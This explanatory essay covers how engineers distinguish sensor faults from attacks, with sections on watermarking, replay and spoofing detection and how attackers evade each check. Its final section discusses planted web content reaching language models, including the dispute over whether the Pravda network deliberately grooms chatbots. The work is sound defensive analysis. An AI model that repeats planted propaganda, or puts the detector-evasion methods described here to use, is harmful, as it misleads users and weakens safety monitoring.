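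Aljumaily and colleagues tested how well a classifier works when moved to another site. At the original oilfield, it scored 0.82 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and wrong labels, averaged over normal operation, faults, weather effects and attacks. The score fell to about 0.58 without a model of how the instruments' readings relate to each other.

They then applied the classifier unchanged to a simulated site with different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments. The score dropped to 0.15, and false alarms rose to about one every two days. The classifier labelled every alarm as an attack, so its record would have looked perfect to anyone who checked only the attacks.

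Refitting the physical model to the new site restored the score to 0.83. The refit used 60 simulated three-day periods of normal operation, about six months of data, but no new examples of faults or attacks, which is encouraging because normal data is easy to collect. However, the same simulator had produced both sites, so the same equations applied to both, and a real oilfield would not follow them as closely.

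### Identifying a sensor by its noise

Small differences in manufacture give each sensor slightly different noise, even among sensors of the same model. In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) used this noise as a fingerprint. They recorded 44 sensors, some in two water test plants and some in a laboratory, while the measured quantity was steady. For 20 cheap ultrasonic sensors, they divided the data into two-minute pieces and described each piece by eight numbers, including its average, spread and the frequencies it contained. They then tested whether a classifier could identify which sensor had produced each piece.

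It identified the right sensor in 96.4% of the pieces. Across the sensor types tested, accuracy ranged from 90% for some ultrasonic sensors to 99% for a pair of radar level sensors. One set of recordings covered six months. The researchers also moved the level sensors between tanks to check that the fingerprint came from the sensor and not the tank.

Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa also carried out physical attacks. They used a second ultrasonic device to send false echoes to a sensor measuring its distance from a wall, which changed the noise in the readings. The classifier detected the attack with 99.3% to 100% accuracy, depending on the group of sensors. This result is more convincing than the same score in a simulation would be, because the attacks were on real sensors.

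The fingerprint shows whether the usual sensor is working normally, but not what caused a change. It changes when an intruder swaps the sensor, and also when a technician replaces a worn one. A constant reading contains no noise, so the method flags it whether someone cut the cable or the cable broke. Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa expect wear to alter the noise and recommend retraining the classifier after every maintenance cycle. The classifier recognised the least distinctive of the cheap sensors only 86% of the time, so that sensor would fail about one check in seven even when healthy.

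Attackers can avoid detection by replaying old readings, which include the correct noise. They can also learn a sensor's noise and add it to false values. Neither attack requires access to the sensor itself. Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa acknowledge both weaknesses.

The evidence for these methods varies in how closely it resembles a real attack:

| Method | Source of the attacks | Did the attacker adapt to the method? | Tested on another plant or vehicle? |
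|---|---|---|---|
| Transient fault model, Park and colleagues | Values added to real recordings | Yes, and detection failed on the real vehicle's data | Only simulated systems with the same fault models |
| Oilfield classifier, Aljumaily and colleagues | Simulation | Partly: one attacker knew the physical model, and the classifier blamed an attack in only 2% of cases | A second simulated site, where it failed until refitted |
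| Motor classifier, Yang and colleagues | Simulation | No, the attacks imitated faults to fool older detectors | No |
| Power-grid classifier, Soupionis and colleagues | Simulated grid, emulated network | No | No |
| Noise fingerprints, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa | Real interference in a laboratory | No | Two water plants, but each sensor needs its own fingerprint |

### Adding records from the network

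If the readings fit both explanations, network records may still help tell them apart. An intruder who alters data on its way to the control room can imitate a leak perfectly in the pressure readings, but may leave unusual traffic on the network. Ahmed and colleagues (2020) therefore recommend combining network data with process data. The attacker then has to imitate a fault in both, and the total variation distance between the data produced by the two causes can only stay the same or grow.

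*Classifying network abnormalities into faults and attacks in IoT-based cyber physical systems* (2020) uses network behaviour to distinguish failed components from attacks in a smart home that manages its energy use. Its classifier was right more than 85% of the time in a simulation and on a physical test system.

To find where a value changed, Ahsan and colleagues compare it at the measuring device, in the network packet and in the receiving program's log. They also check it against a record of normal values and trace how the program uses it. In one example, a measurement was about 1.97 million in all three places, which was outside the normal range, so they concluded that the equipment was faulty. In another, the measurement was about 1.16 million at the device but 1.43 million in the packet and the log, so they concluded that someone had altered it on the way. In two other cases, the inputs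 agreed but a later value in the program did not follow from them, which they took as a sign that an attacker had corrupted the computer's memory.

Comparing the readings at the device, in the packet and in the log can locate a change that no analysis of the final reading would reveal. But using the comparison to identify the cause depends on assumptions about what happens at each place. If someone holds a heater beside a thermometer, all three readings will match, and the method will wrongly classify the manipulation as a fault. It will also classify a gateway bug as an attack if the bug converts the units wrongly, because the device and packet readings will differ.

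An attacker can exploit these rules too. In their fifth case, Ahsan and colleagues started with a real fault and had an attacker slightly alter the value in the packet. The method then attributed the whole failure to false data and missed the equipment fault. An operator who trusted that result would search the network and find the intruder, but would leave the broken device in service.

Ahsan and colleagues constructed the events in all five cases, so the cases illustrate the reasoning but give no error rate. The method also requires records that the attacker has not altered. Someone who controls both the device and the logging program could make the three values agree, and the false reading would then look like an equipment fault.

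## Can a system run a test that exposes an attacker but not a fault?

A controller can test a sensor by slightly varying the commands it sends to equipment and checking whether the readings respond. Suppose a controller holds the water in a tank at a steady level. Each minute it randomly pumps in slightly more or less water than planned, enough to raise or lower the level by 1 mm, and keeps the choices secret. Engineers call this secret variation a watermark.

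If the secret changes over four minutes are +1, −1, −1 and +1 mm, a healthy sensor shows that pattern on top of the planned changes. So does a sensor that always reads 20 mm too high, because a constant error doesn't affect the changes between readings. A replayed recording contains the random choices from the day it was made. Each has a 50% chance of matching today's choice, so the chance of ten matches in a row is 1 in 1,024.

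Real readings also contain noise. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) explains the method with a one-line model, which can take the form

y[t+1] = a y[t] + b (u[t] + e[t]) + w[t]

where y is the reading, u is the planned command, e is the secret variation and w is noise. The numbers a and b describe how the equipment behaves. The controller subtracts the part it expected, a y[t] + b u[t], which leaves b e[t] + w[t] if the sensor is healthy. It then multiplies each remainder by e[t] and averages the results. A constant bias cancels out because e is positive as often as negative. The average stays well above zero if the readings respond to the watermark, and falls to about zero if they come from a recording.

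In the tank, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5 mm, five times the size of the watermark. After 900 readings, the average is about 1 for a live sensor and 0 for a recording, with a random error of about 0.17. A threshold of 0.5 would give the wrong answer roughly 0.1% of the time. At one reading a minute, 900 readings take 15 hours. A 2 mm watermark gives the same accuracy with 225 readings, in less than four hours.

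### The cost in control performance

The watermark makes the water level fluctuate more than it needs to. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, give the cost for a standard type of controller, which minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. With a single command and a single quantity to control, the watermark increases this sum by

ΔJ = (V + B²S) Q

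where Q is the variance of the watermark, V is the penalty on control effort, B is the effect of a command on the equipment, and S is the future cost of disturbing it. Doubling the size of the watermark quadruples its variance, and therefore its cost. In the tank example it also cuts the detection time to a quarter, so the operator pays for speed in proportion. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes the usual compromise, which is to set a limit on the performance loss and choose the watermark that detects attacks best within it.

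Some control systems can detect a replay without a watermark. Liu, Mo and Johansson explain that in these systems the mismatch between the recording and the controller's predictions grows until an ordinary residual test detects it. In other systems the mismatch shrinks away, and the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate.

A controller can disturb the equipment less by applying the watermark only at intervals, though a replay may then go unnoticed until the next watermark. The sensor can also add a watermark to its own readings, and the receiving computer removes it before the controller uses them. This doesn't disturb the equipment, but it protects the readings only after the sensor has added the watermark.

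In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) trained a program to adjust the watermark's strength in machine tools, rewarding it for saving energy, keeping the machine accurate and detecting replays confidently. In simulations, a version rewarded only for detection caught replays immediately but degraded the machine's performance about 100 times as much as the version rewarded for all three. A version rewarded only for saving energy barely affected the machine but took an average of 34 steps to detect a replay, compared with about one for the version rewarded for all three.

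They then tried the balanced version on a real stepper motor, similar to those in 3D printers. The attacker replayed old position readings while reversing the motor's commands, and the detector's estimated probability of an attack reached 100% within five readings. This is better evidence than a simulation because the motor had real communication delays and timing errors. But the test included only one replay attack and no sensor fault, so it shows that the method can detect an attack quickly but doesn't show whether it can tell an attack from a fault.

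Most of the theory assumes linear equipment, for which engineers can calculate the watermark's effects exactly. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the theory to nonlinear equipment by bounding how much a change in the input can alter the output. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) takes advantage of nonlinearity. When it is unclear which sensors a vehicle's control system should trust, the system chooses a command for which the competing explanations predict clearly different results. For example, a drone might make a particular turn and compare the motion that each set of sensors reports.

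### What a missing watermark means

A watermark tests whether the readings still respond to the equipment. It does not test intent, and some faults also make the watermark disappear:

| Cause | Does the watermark still appear in the readings? |
|---|---|
| Sensor with a constant bias | Yes |
| Attacker who adds a constant to live readings | Yes |
| Covert attacker who removes only the effect of their own commands | Yes |
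| Stuck sensor | No |
| Pump that no longer obeys commands | No |
| Software bug that resends old readings | No |
| Replay attack | No |

Some of these cases are easy to tell apart in other ways. A stuck sensor repeats one value, while a recording contains normal noise. A technician can also check whether the pump is running. But a bug that resends an old file, as happened with the temperature record of October 2008, produces the same readings as a deliberate replay.

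The watermark is therefore good at separating a replay from a bias, which is a narrower task than separating attacks from faults. It also has to stay secret, because an attacker who can read the commands and knows how the equipment responds can add the expected response to false readings.

### Testing two explanations after an alarm

*Identification of Sensor Replay Attacks and Physical Faults for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Keliris and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that starts after a watermark or similar test has raised an alarm. The controller switches off the secret variation, and the method covers two possible explanations for the alarm, a replay attack and a constant sensor bias.

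A replay attack and a constant sensor bias produce errors that develop differently over time. Suppose an attacker replays yesterday's temperatures to a room's heating controller. The controller sends the same commands as it did yesterday. If the real room was 8 °C colder than the recording when the replay began, the same heating gradually brings the room towards the recorded temperatures. The gap might shrink to 4 °C after an hour, 2 °C after two and 1 °C after three. A sensor with a constant bias of 8 °C would still read 8 °C too high after three hours.

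Zhang and colleagues write the error in both cases as F(t)θ, where θ is an unknown constant and F(t) is a known pattern. For a bias, F(t) is simply 1 for each sensor. For a replay it is

F(t) = C e^(A(t − T))

where T is the time of the alarm, A describes how the equipment changes without new commands, and C describes what the sensors measure. In the heating example, this is the pattern that halves every hour.

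One estimator assumes a replay and another assumes a bias. Each adjusts its own θ to fit the readings and calculates a residual from the remaining mismatch. Each residual has a threshold that it cannot exceed if the estimator's assumption is correct. If the replay estimator's residual exceeds its threshold, the method rules out a replay and reports a bias. If the bias estimator's residual exceeds its threshold, the method reports a replay. If both residuals stay below their thresholds, as they do after a false alarm, the method gives no answer.

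Zhang and colleagues tested the method in two runs of a simulated plant with two sensors. In one run the attacker replayed 49.5 seconds of old readings, and in the other the sensors developed biases of 12 and 13 units. The method identified the cause correctly both times. Two runs are too few to estimate an error rate, and the model contained no noise. The researchers leave noise for future work.

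The method also depends on strong assumptions. The plant must be linear, its model must be exact, and only one of the two threats can be present at a time. The method assumes that the attacker replaces readings but does not alter commands, although attackers usually replay readings to hide other tampering. The two error patterns must also differ enough to be told apart. In a tank that doesn't leak, the gap between the real and recorded water levels would stay constant, just like a bias.

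The method can only return one of the two explanations on its list, so if an attacker adds a constant 8 °C to live readings, it will report a fault because a constant error matches a bias. A companion paper by the same group, *Discrimination between Replay Attacks and Sensor Faults for Cyber-Physical Systems*, covers sensors that save bandwidth by transmitting only when their readings have changed enough. That version of the method can confirm a bias but not a replay.

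### A detector at each end of the network

Xue and colleagues check the data at both ends of the network instead of adding a secret signal. The detector at the controller runs an ordinary residual test. A second detector, next to the plant, runs a copy of the controller and compares the commands that arrive with those the controller should have sent for the sensor's actual readings.

Suppose a controller commands 100 watts of heating for every degree below 20 °C. The room is at 18 °C, but a fault makes the sensor read 16 °C. The controller's model predicted 18 °C, so the detector at the controller raises an alarm. The controller commands 400 watts, which is correct for a reading of 16 °C, so the detector at the plant raises no alarm.

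Suppose an attacker replays readings of 18 °C while switching the heating off. The detector at the controller raises no alarm because the readings match its prediction. But the room cools to 12 °C, and the detector at the plant predicts a command for 800 watts. It raises an alarm because it receives a command for 0 watts instead.

| What is happening | Detector at the controller | Detector at the plant |
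|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | Quiet | Quiet |
| Fault | Alarm | Quiet |
| Covert, replay or zero-dynamics attack | Quiet | Alarm |
| Fault and covert attack together | Alarm | Alarm |
| Fault and replay attack together | Quiet | Alarm |

In the last case, the recording hides the fault as well as the attack. An operator who removed the intruder might then discover a broken sensor. Xue and colleagues suggest recognising this situation by combining the detectors with an active test such as a watermark.

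To defeat both detectors, an attacker has to send readings to the controller that fit the controller's commands, and send commands to the plant that fit the plant's real readings. The second requirement makes it hard to do damage. If the room is at 12 °C, the detector at the plant accepts only the correct command, 800 watts, which heats the room as it should.

Algebra for a simplified system gives the same result. In this system, an extra command p changes the plant's reading by Gp, and the controller responds to a reading error q with a command Kq. Hiding the attack from the detector at the controller requires q = −Gp. Hiding it from the detector at the plant requires p = −Kq. Together, these give (1 − KG)p = 0, so p must be zero unless KG equals 1. Xue and colleagues prove a general version of this result for signals that an attacker adds to a noiseless linear system.

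An attacker could still make changes small enough that noise hides them from both detectors. They could also take over the detector at the plant, or block its alarm on the way to the operator.

A bug in the network software can also produce a misleading pattern. If it changes the readings, the commands will not match the real temperature, and the detector at the plant will raise an alarm as if there were an attack. A clumsy attacker who adds 5 °C to the readings on the network can set off both detectors, which the decision rule classifies as a fault and an attack together. The two detectors separate problems in the plant and its sensors from problems on the network, so they can tell faults from attacks only if all faults are in the plant or its sensors and all attacks are on the network.

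Xue and colleagues tested the detectors in simulations of a drone and an electrical circuit. They also assumed that the copy of the controller has the target, such as the 20 °C setting, and that the target is zero or follows a fixed pattern. If the control room changed the setting without sending the new setting to the plant, the correct new commands would look like an attack.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) develop the idea further in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*. They show mathematically that the control room has trouble telling faults from attacks by itself because both affect its data in the same way. At the plant, however, faults and attacks affect different combinations of commands and readings.

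Li and colleagues propose three arrangements. In one, both detectors run at the plant and share most of their calculations. In another, the attack detector runs at the plant and sends its result through an encrypted channel to the control room, where the fault detector runs. Encryption makes the result harder to forge or alter, but an intruder might still block it.

The last arrangement is for control rooms that change the target during operation. The plant adds a private term to its commands and never sends that term over the network, so an attacker who sees all the traffic still lacks the information needed to stay hidden. But the system stops checking for attacks once it has detected a fault, because the fault disturbs the signal used to find them. Li and colleagues consider this acceptable in engineering practice, but an attacker could wait for a fault, or cause one, and act while the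 check is off.

They also describe a watermark that need not disturb the equipment. The control room calculates the watermark from the residual and adds it to the command. The plant calculates the same signal and subtracts it before the command reaches the machine. If the readings have changed on the way to the control room, the two calculations differ and the subtraction leaves a remainder.

### Challenge and response

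Sensors that emit a signal and measure its echo, such as radar, laser scanners and ultrasonic parking sensors, can run a test without moving any equipment. An ultrasonic sensor, for example, can skip a pulse at a random moment and listen anyway. A skipped pulse produces no genuine echo, so any echo that arrives must come from another source. Security researchers call this challenge and response.

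Varying the timing of the pulses works in a similar way. If an attacker sends false echoes at regular intervals but the pulses are irregular, the false object appears to jump around. The attacker can avoid this by waiting for each pulse before sending an echo, but any delay makes the object look further away. For a laser scanner, a delay of 100 nanoseconds adds 15 metres. An attacker who cannot predict the pulses therefore has difficulty creating a false object closer than their own device.

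A broken sensor is unlikely to produce a clean echo during a random silence, so such an echo is good evidence of an outside source. But that source may be another car's parking sensor, sending ultrasound at the same moment without any intent to deceive. Identifying an attack requires further evidence, such as false echoes that adjust when the sensor changes its timing.

### What a signature can prove

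Cryptographic authentication checks that a message is authentic, not that the measurement in it is correct. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each reading and sends both. The receiver checks that the code matches the reading. If an intruder without the key changes 14.0 °C to 17.0 °C, the check fails. With a digital signature, the receiver needs only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Each message should also include a time or serial number, because otherwise an old reading resent with its original signature would pass.

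A valid signature shows that the message came from someone with the key and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the sensor's reading was correct. If the Paris thermometer had signed its readings, it would have signed the suspicious peaks too, whoever or whatever heated the air. A thermometer with a two-degree bias would also sign every wrong reading.

Signatures can still help narrow down the cause of a strange reading. If the signature is valid, an operator can largely rule out tampering on the network and should inspect the sensor, its surroundings and the security of its key. An invalid signature could be due to an intruder, a damaged message or a technician who installed the wrong key. A checksum helps to identify messages damaged by accident in transmission. A wrong key usually makes every message fail the signature check from the moment it is installed.

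### Satellite navigation

Several of these tests can work together in a satellite-navigation receiver. The receiver measures when signals arrive from at least four satellites and calculates its position from the differences. The signals are weaker at ground level than the receiver's own background noise, so a small transmitter nearby can overpower them. The receiver cannot send the satellites a challenge because it cannot transmit to them.

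A system that uses satellite navigation has to consider three main explanations for trouble. The receiver or a satellite may have failed, or somebody may be drowning out the signals (jamming) or imitating them (spoofing). Radio power is a useful first clue. If the antenna cable breaks, the receiver loses all the satellites while the power stays normal or drops. Jamming also makes the receiver lose them, but the power rises. Spoofing may raise the power slightly, though a careful spoofer can keep the increase small, and the signals stay clear enough for the receiver to keep calculating a position.

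The direction of the signals is harder to imitate. Real satellites are spread across the sky, whereas a simple spoofer sends all its false signals from one antenna. A receiver with two or more antennas can compare how each signal arrives at them. If eight satellites all seem to be in the same direction, a fault in one satellite cannot explain it. A spoofer could use several transmitters in different places, but this takes much more equipment and coordination.

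Inertial sensors provide another check because they measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, which a radio spoofer cannot alter. If the satellite position jumps 500 metres in a second while the inertial sensors show steady flight, the satellite position is wrong. But inertial errors grow over time, and a typical airliner's system may drift by about one nautical mile an hour, or half a metre a second. A spoofer who moves the false position more slowly than that can avoid detection for a while, because the discrepancy looks like normal drift.

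Europe's Galileo satellites also authenticate their navigation messages, which contain their orbits and clock corrections. The service became operational in July 2025. Each satellite sends a code with its message and publishes the key to that code about 30 seconds later. The receiver stores the message, waits for the key, and uses a chain of earlier keys to confirm that the new key came from Galileo. A spoofer cannot calculate the code in time because the key is still secret. The receiver's clock must be roughly right, or a spoofer could fool it with a key that is already public.

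This protects the contents of the message but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. An attacker can receive genuine signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another. The codes remain valid, and the victim's receiver calculates the position of the attacker's receiving antenna. A more skilled attacker can delay each satellite's signal separately, and a delay of one microsecond adds about 300 metres to the apparent distance.

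| Evidence | Failure | Jamming | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio power | Normal or low | High | Normal or slightly high |
| Satellite signals | One or all may disappear | Weak or missing | Usually clear |
| Direction of signals | Normal | Noise comes from the jammer | Often all from one direction |
| Comparison with inertial sensors | May disagree | Often no position to compare | Disagrees, unless the false position moves slowly |
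| Galileo authentication | Passes if messages arrive intact | Often too little data to check | Fails for invented messages, passes for rebroadcast ones |

These clues help identify the physical cause more than the motive. A faulty amplifier can accidentally transmit noise on the satellite frequencies, producing the same pattern in the receiver as deliberate jamming. Spoofing has fewer innocent explanations, since a convincing set of false satellite signals rarely arises by chance. Still, the signals might be laboratory test signals that have leaked out of the building.

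Comparing receivers also helps. One ship that reports being at an airport may have a broken receiver, but if dozens of unrelated ships in the same area do so at once, a common radio source is much more likely. A satellite or software error could also affect many ships, but usually over a much larger area. Regional clusters, such as the hot spots in the Georgia Tech study, are therefore hard to explain by broken receivers.

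People can suspect an attack before checking this evidence. On 31 August 2025, a plane carrying Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, landed at Plovdiv in Bulgaria. The Commission said the next day that the plane had experienced jamming and that the Bulgarian authorities suspected Russia. But the flight-tracking company Flightradar24 reported that the plane's transponder had signalled good navigation quality from take-off to landing. On 4 September, Bulgaria's prime minister said the evidence did not show jamming.

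The transponder data is strong evidence against prolonged jamming, which would normally have lowered the reported quality. It is weaker evidence against spoofing, because a receiver can report high quality for a false position. To check for spoofing, investigators would need to compare the reported track with radar or with the plane's inertial sensors.

In November 2025, pilots approaching Delhi reported spoofing while using satellite guidance to land. India's aviation minister told parliament that flights using runways with conventional radio guidance were not affected. A broken receiver is an unlikely cause because several aircraft reported the problem. The ground-based radio guidance still worked, so pilots had a source that did not depend on the satellites. Who sent the false signals, and why, cannot be determined from this evidence.

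### Feeds that cannot be probed

Most of these tests require some control over the equipment, the sensor or the format of its messages, which many users of data do not have. A forecasting centre, for example, cannot warm the air over another country by a secret amount to see whether a thermometer there responds. It can ask the station's owner to sign the readings, but the owner may refuse, and a signature would not reveal that someone had placed a heater beside the instrument.

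Natural changes can sometimes replace a watermark. When a band of cloud passes over a region, the temperature falls at one station after another, and a replayed recording from last week will not show the drop at the right time. But the forecaster cannot keep this signal secret, so an attacker can watch the same clouds, or read the neighbouring stations' public data, and add a suitable drop to the false readings. The test also misses someone who heats the sensor by a constant amount, since the reading still falls when the cloud arrives.

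Someone who relies on a web page has even fewer tests available. They can reload the page or compare it with an older copy, but they cannot change the event it describes to see whether the text changes too.

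## How can a model tell mistaken web pages from planted ones?

Language models are trained on a huge number of web pages, and chatbots with a search tool also retrieve a few while answering a question. Some of these pages contain mistakes, and others contain falsehoods that someone planted.

Many sensor checks rely on physical limits, such as how fast a pump can fill a tank, but no such limits apply to what someone can write on a web page. A model can estimate how unusual a claim is, but real news is often unusual, and a competent liar writes something plausible. The remaining check is to compare the page with others, which is less reliable than comparing thermometers because web publishers copy each other.

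### Ten sites with one origin

Suppose a chatbot has to answer a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely at the start. Any website that does its own research gets such questions right 80% of the time. If one site says yes, the odds that yes is correct are 4 to 1. If ten sites research the question independently and all say yes, each multiplies the odds by 4, which gives about a million to 1. But if nine of them copied the first, the odds are still 4 to 1, because only one site did any research.

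The chatbot usually can't be sure which of these happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the sites copied one source. The probability that all ten say yes is then

if yes is correct: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.177

if no is correct: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.020

The odds are only about 9 to 1, so a modest suspicion of copying removes nearly all the value of the other nine sites. Ninety more sites saying yes would lower the odds to 4 to 1, because a hundred independent sites that are each wrong 20% of the time would almost never all agree, so their agreement suggests copying.

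Software can find copies by looking for long runs of identical words, though translation or rewriting can hide a copy from this kind of search. The Information Laundromat, a tool from the Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) and two partners, also looks for similarities in websites' metadata, the technical details behind their pages. Its developers used it to search for copies of more than 1,500 articles by RT, a Russian state broadcaster.

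Finding that web pages share an origin does not show whether an error was deliberate. Ten newspapers may reprint a news agency's typing mistake, or one propagandist may run ten websites. Knowing who wrote the text and what else they have written helps tell these cases apart.

### Wikipedia's good-faith scores

Wikipedia records this information for every edit, and its volunteers have tried to separate mistakes from malice on a large scale. Halfaker and Geiger (2019) describe ORES, a scoring service at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers. Patrollers, the volunteers who review new edits, wanted to treat vandals differently from newcomers who had misunderstood a rule. ORES therefore used one model to estimate whether an edit damaged the article and another to estimate whether the editor had acted in good faith.

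Volunteers labelled thousands of edits to train the models. The labelling page hid the editor's identity to reduce prejudice against particular kinds of editor. The good-faith label was still a volunteer's impression, because Wikimedia's *Edit Quality* defines it by whether the editor seems to have meant well. A bug listed on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's task tracker, also counted edits without a good-faith label as bad faith.

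In tests on 19,460 English edits in July 2017, also reported on Wikimedia Phabricator, the best good-faith model scored 0.907 and the best damage model 0.922. A score of 0.907 means the model would rank a random good-faith edit above a random bad-faith one about 91% of the time. Because damage is rare, a model with a high score can still raise many false alarms. Halfaker and Geiger give figures for a damage model that, in a test on 19,445 edits, caught 412 of the 743 damaging ones and wrongly flagged 713 harmless ones.

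Damaging but well-meant edits were the hardest to find, and they were the ones Wikipedia patrollers most wanted to treat gently. Halfak (2017) investigated why a new review tool found no edits that were both "likely" damaging and "very likely" in good faith, in *Lack of intersection between damaging & goodfaith for English Wikipedia*. The solution was to loosen the thresholds. In a sample of 30 edits that met the looser thresholds, 19 were damaging in some way, so more than a third of the supposed mistakes were harmless.

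The difficulty probably arises because both models used the same evidence. Wikimedia's *How to train a model* gives them identical inputs, including the changed text, the editor's comment and the editor's user rights, and changes only the labels. A swear word or a deleted paragraph makes an edit look both damaging and malicious, so few edits score high for both damage and good faith.

An editor's history can provide evidence that a single edit doesn't. In Techdirt's *Using AI To Detect Problematic Edits On Wikipedia*, Halfaker suggests that a run of bad scores probably indicates a vandal, while a few bad scores among many good ones probably indicate an honest contributor. This makes sense for established editors, but a newcomer has no history, and a patient attacker can build a good one before planting anything.

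### The effect on newcomers

Mistaking an error for vandalism can drive away someone who would have become a useful editor. Halfaker and Geiger attribute a long decline in the number of Wikipedia editors partly to quality-control tools that favoured speed and sent newcomers standard warnings. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) cites several studies in which newcomers were less likely to continue after moderators penalised them, especially without a clear explanation.

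Models that detect damaging edits can be biased against new and unregistered editors. Halfaker and Geiger tested for this by changing only the editor's recorded status and keeping the edit the same. An early model flagged nearly every edit when they marked the editor as new or unregistered. Its replacement was much less biased. In one example, marking the editor as unregistered raised the estimated probability of damage from 6.1% to 8.8%.

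How people used the scores also mattered a lot. On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer's program called PatruBOT automatically reversed every edit above a certain damage score. The threshold was too low, and editors asked the ORES team why the system rated their work so poorly. Other volunteers audited the program's decisions, and an administrator blocked it. A program with a higher threshold replaced it in 2018.

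When people made the final decision, the scores seem to have reduced one kind of unfairness. TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied 23 language editions in which the review page marked suspicious edits with coloured flags. They compared edits scoring just above and just below a flagging threshold, which should be almost equally good. Patrollers reversed flagged edits more often, and the increase was largest for established editors. This suggests that patrollers were already watching newcomers and unregistered editors closely, and that the flags helped them notice bad edits by others. But unregistered editors made 94% of the edits close to the strictest threshold, so any mistakes there mainly affected them.

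Wikimedia began retiring the ORES infrastructure in late 2023. The old good-faith models remained available on its successor, Lift Wing, but Wikimedia did not plan to retrain them. Its newer models predict whether other editors will reverse an edit. The model card for one of them, *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, states that the model is meant to find such edits whether or not the editor meant well.

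Reversals are an easier target than good faith, because Wikipedia records every reversal automatically, whereas someone has to judge good faith by hand. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) used these records to train a model on 47 languages in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*. It was more accurate than ORES and less biased against certain groups of editors. They removed edit wars, in which editors repeatedly reverse each other, because software has trouble telling the vandal from the person repairing the damage. The newer models help patrollers decide which edits to check, but patrollers still have to work out the motive themselves.

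### The dispute over the Pravda network

Intent is harder to establish on most of the web, which has no equivalent of Wikipedia's patrollers or public edit histories. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about why chatbots sometimes repeat claims from Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites. The sites publish almost nothing original. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes them as seemingly independent sites that republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network resembles the ten copied sites in the example but is much larger.

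NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false stories spread by the Moscow-based network. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). They debunked the stories in 48% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

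Sadeghi and Blachez conclude that the Pravda network is deliberately feeding falsehoods to chatbots, a tactic known as LLM grooming. They cite the 3.6 million articles it published in 2024 and a Moscow talk by the propagandist John Mark Dougan, who said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The talk is evidence that Dougan had the idea, but not that Pravda's operators were acting on it.

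The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* describes the group's reasoning that the sites may be meant for machines because they are numerous, repetitive and awkward for people to use. That is possible, but a contractor paid per article might build the same sites. Propaganda agencies also have a reason to exaggerate their reach, since it helps justify their budgets.

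In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested data voids as another explanation. A data void is a topic with few reliable pages. When asked about one, a chatbot with a search tool may use a bad page because it finds nothing better.

On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the site to support a false claim.

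| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers that cited Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| False claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Obscure claims from Pravda's own stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for every type of question. Since the citations appeared only for narrow questions, they think data voids are the better explanation.

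The 416 answers are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Repeated answers to the same question were usually alike, so the sample is closer to 13 questions for each of four chatbots. Almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, and they were unevenly spread across NewsGuard's questions. The appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists none for the question of whether Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network.

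NewsGuard's 33% and the 5% found by Alyukov and colleagues are not directly comparable, because the two teams used different questions and chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for publishing neither its full list of questions nor its rules for classifying answers. They also say that NewsGuard counted some answers as repeating a false claim even though those answers had identified it as disinformation. This is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's separate count of answers that debunked the claims, which made up 48% of the total, but nobody can settle the point without NewsGuard's full data.

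### What evidence could settle the dispute

Grooming and data voids can both be part of the explanation. A lack of reliable pages explains why a chatbot cited a Pravda page, but not why someone published it. Planted pages would also be most effective where they had little competition, so we would expect citations on obscure topics under either theory. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids for this reason.

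Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it applies to Pravda. They would expect a deliberate effort to concentrate on neglected topics, whereas the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, regardless of Western media coverage. This is a reasonable argument against careful targeting but a weaker one against grooming in general, because someone who publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps without looking for them.

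Researchers could test whether Pravda targets topics with few reliable pages in English by comparing its articles with the material it copies. Suppose 20% of the stories in its sources cover such topics. If 20% of Pravda's articles do too, the network is probably copying indiscriminately. If 60% do, someone is probably selecting those topics.

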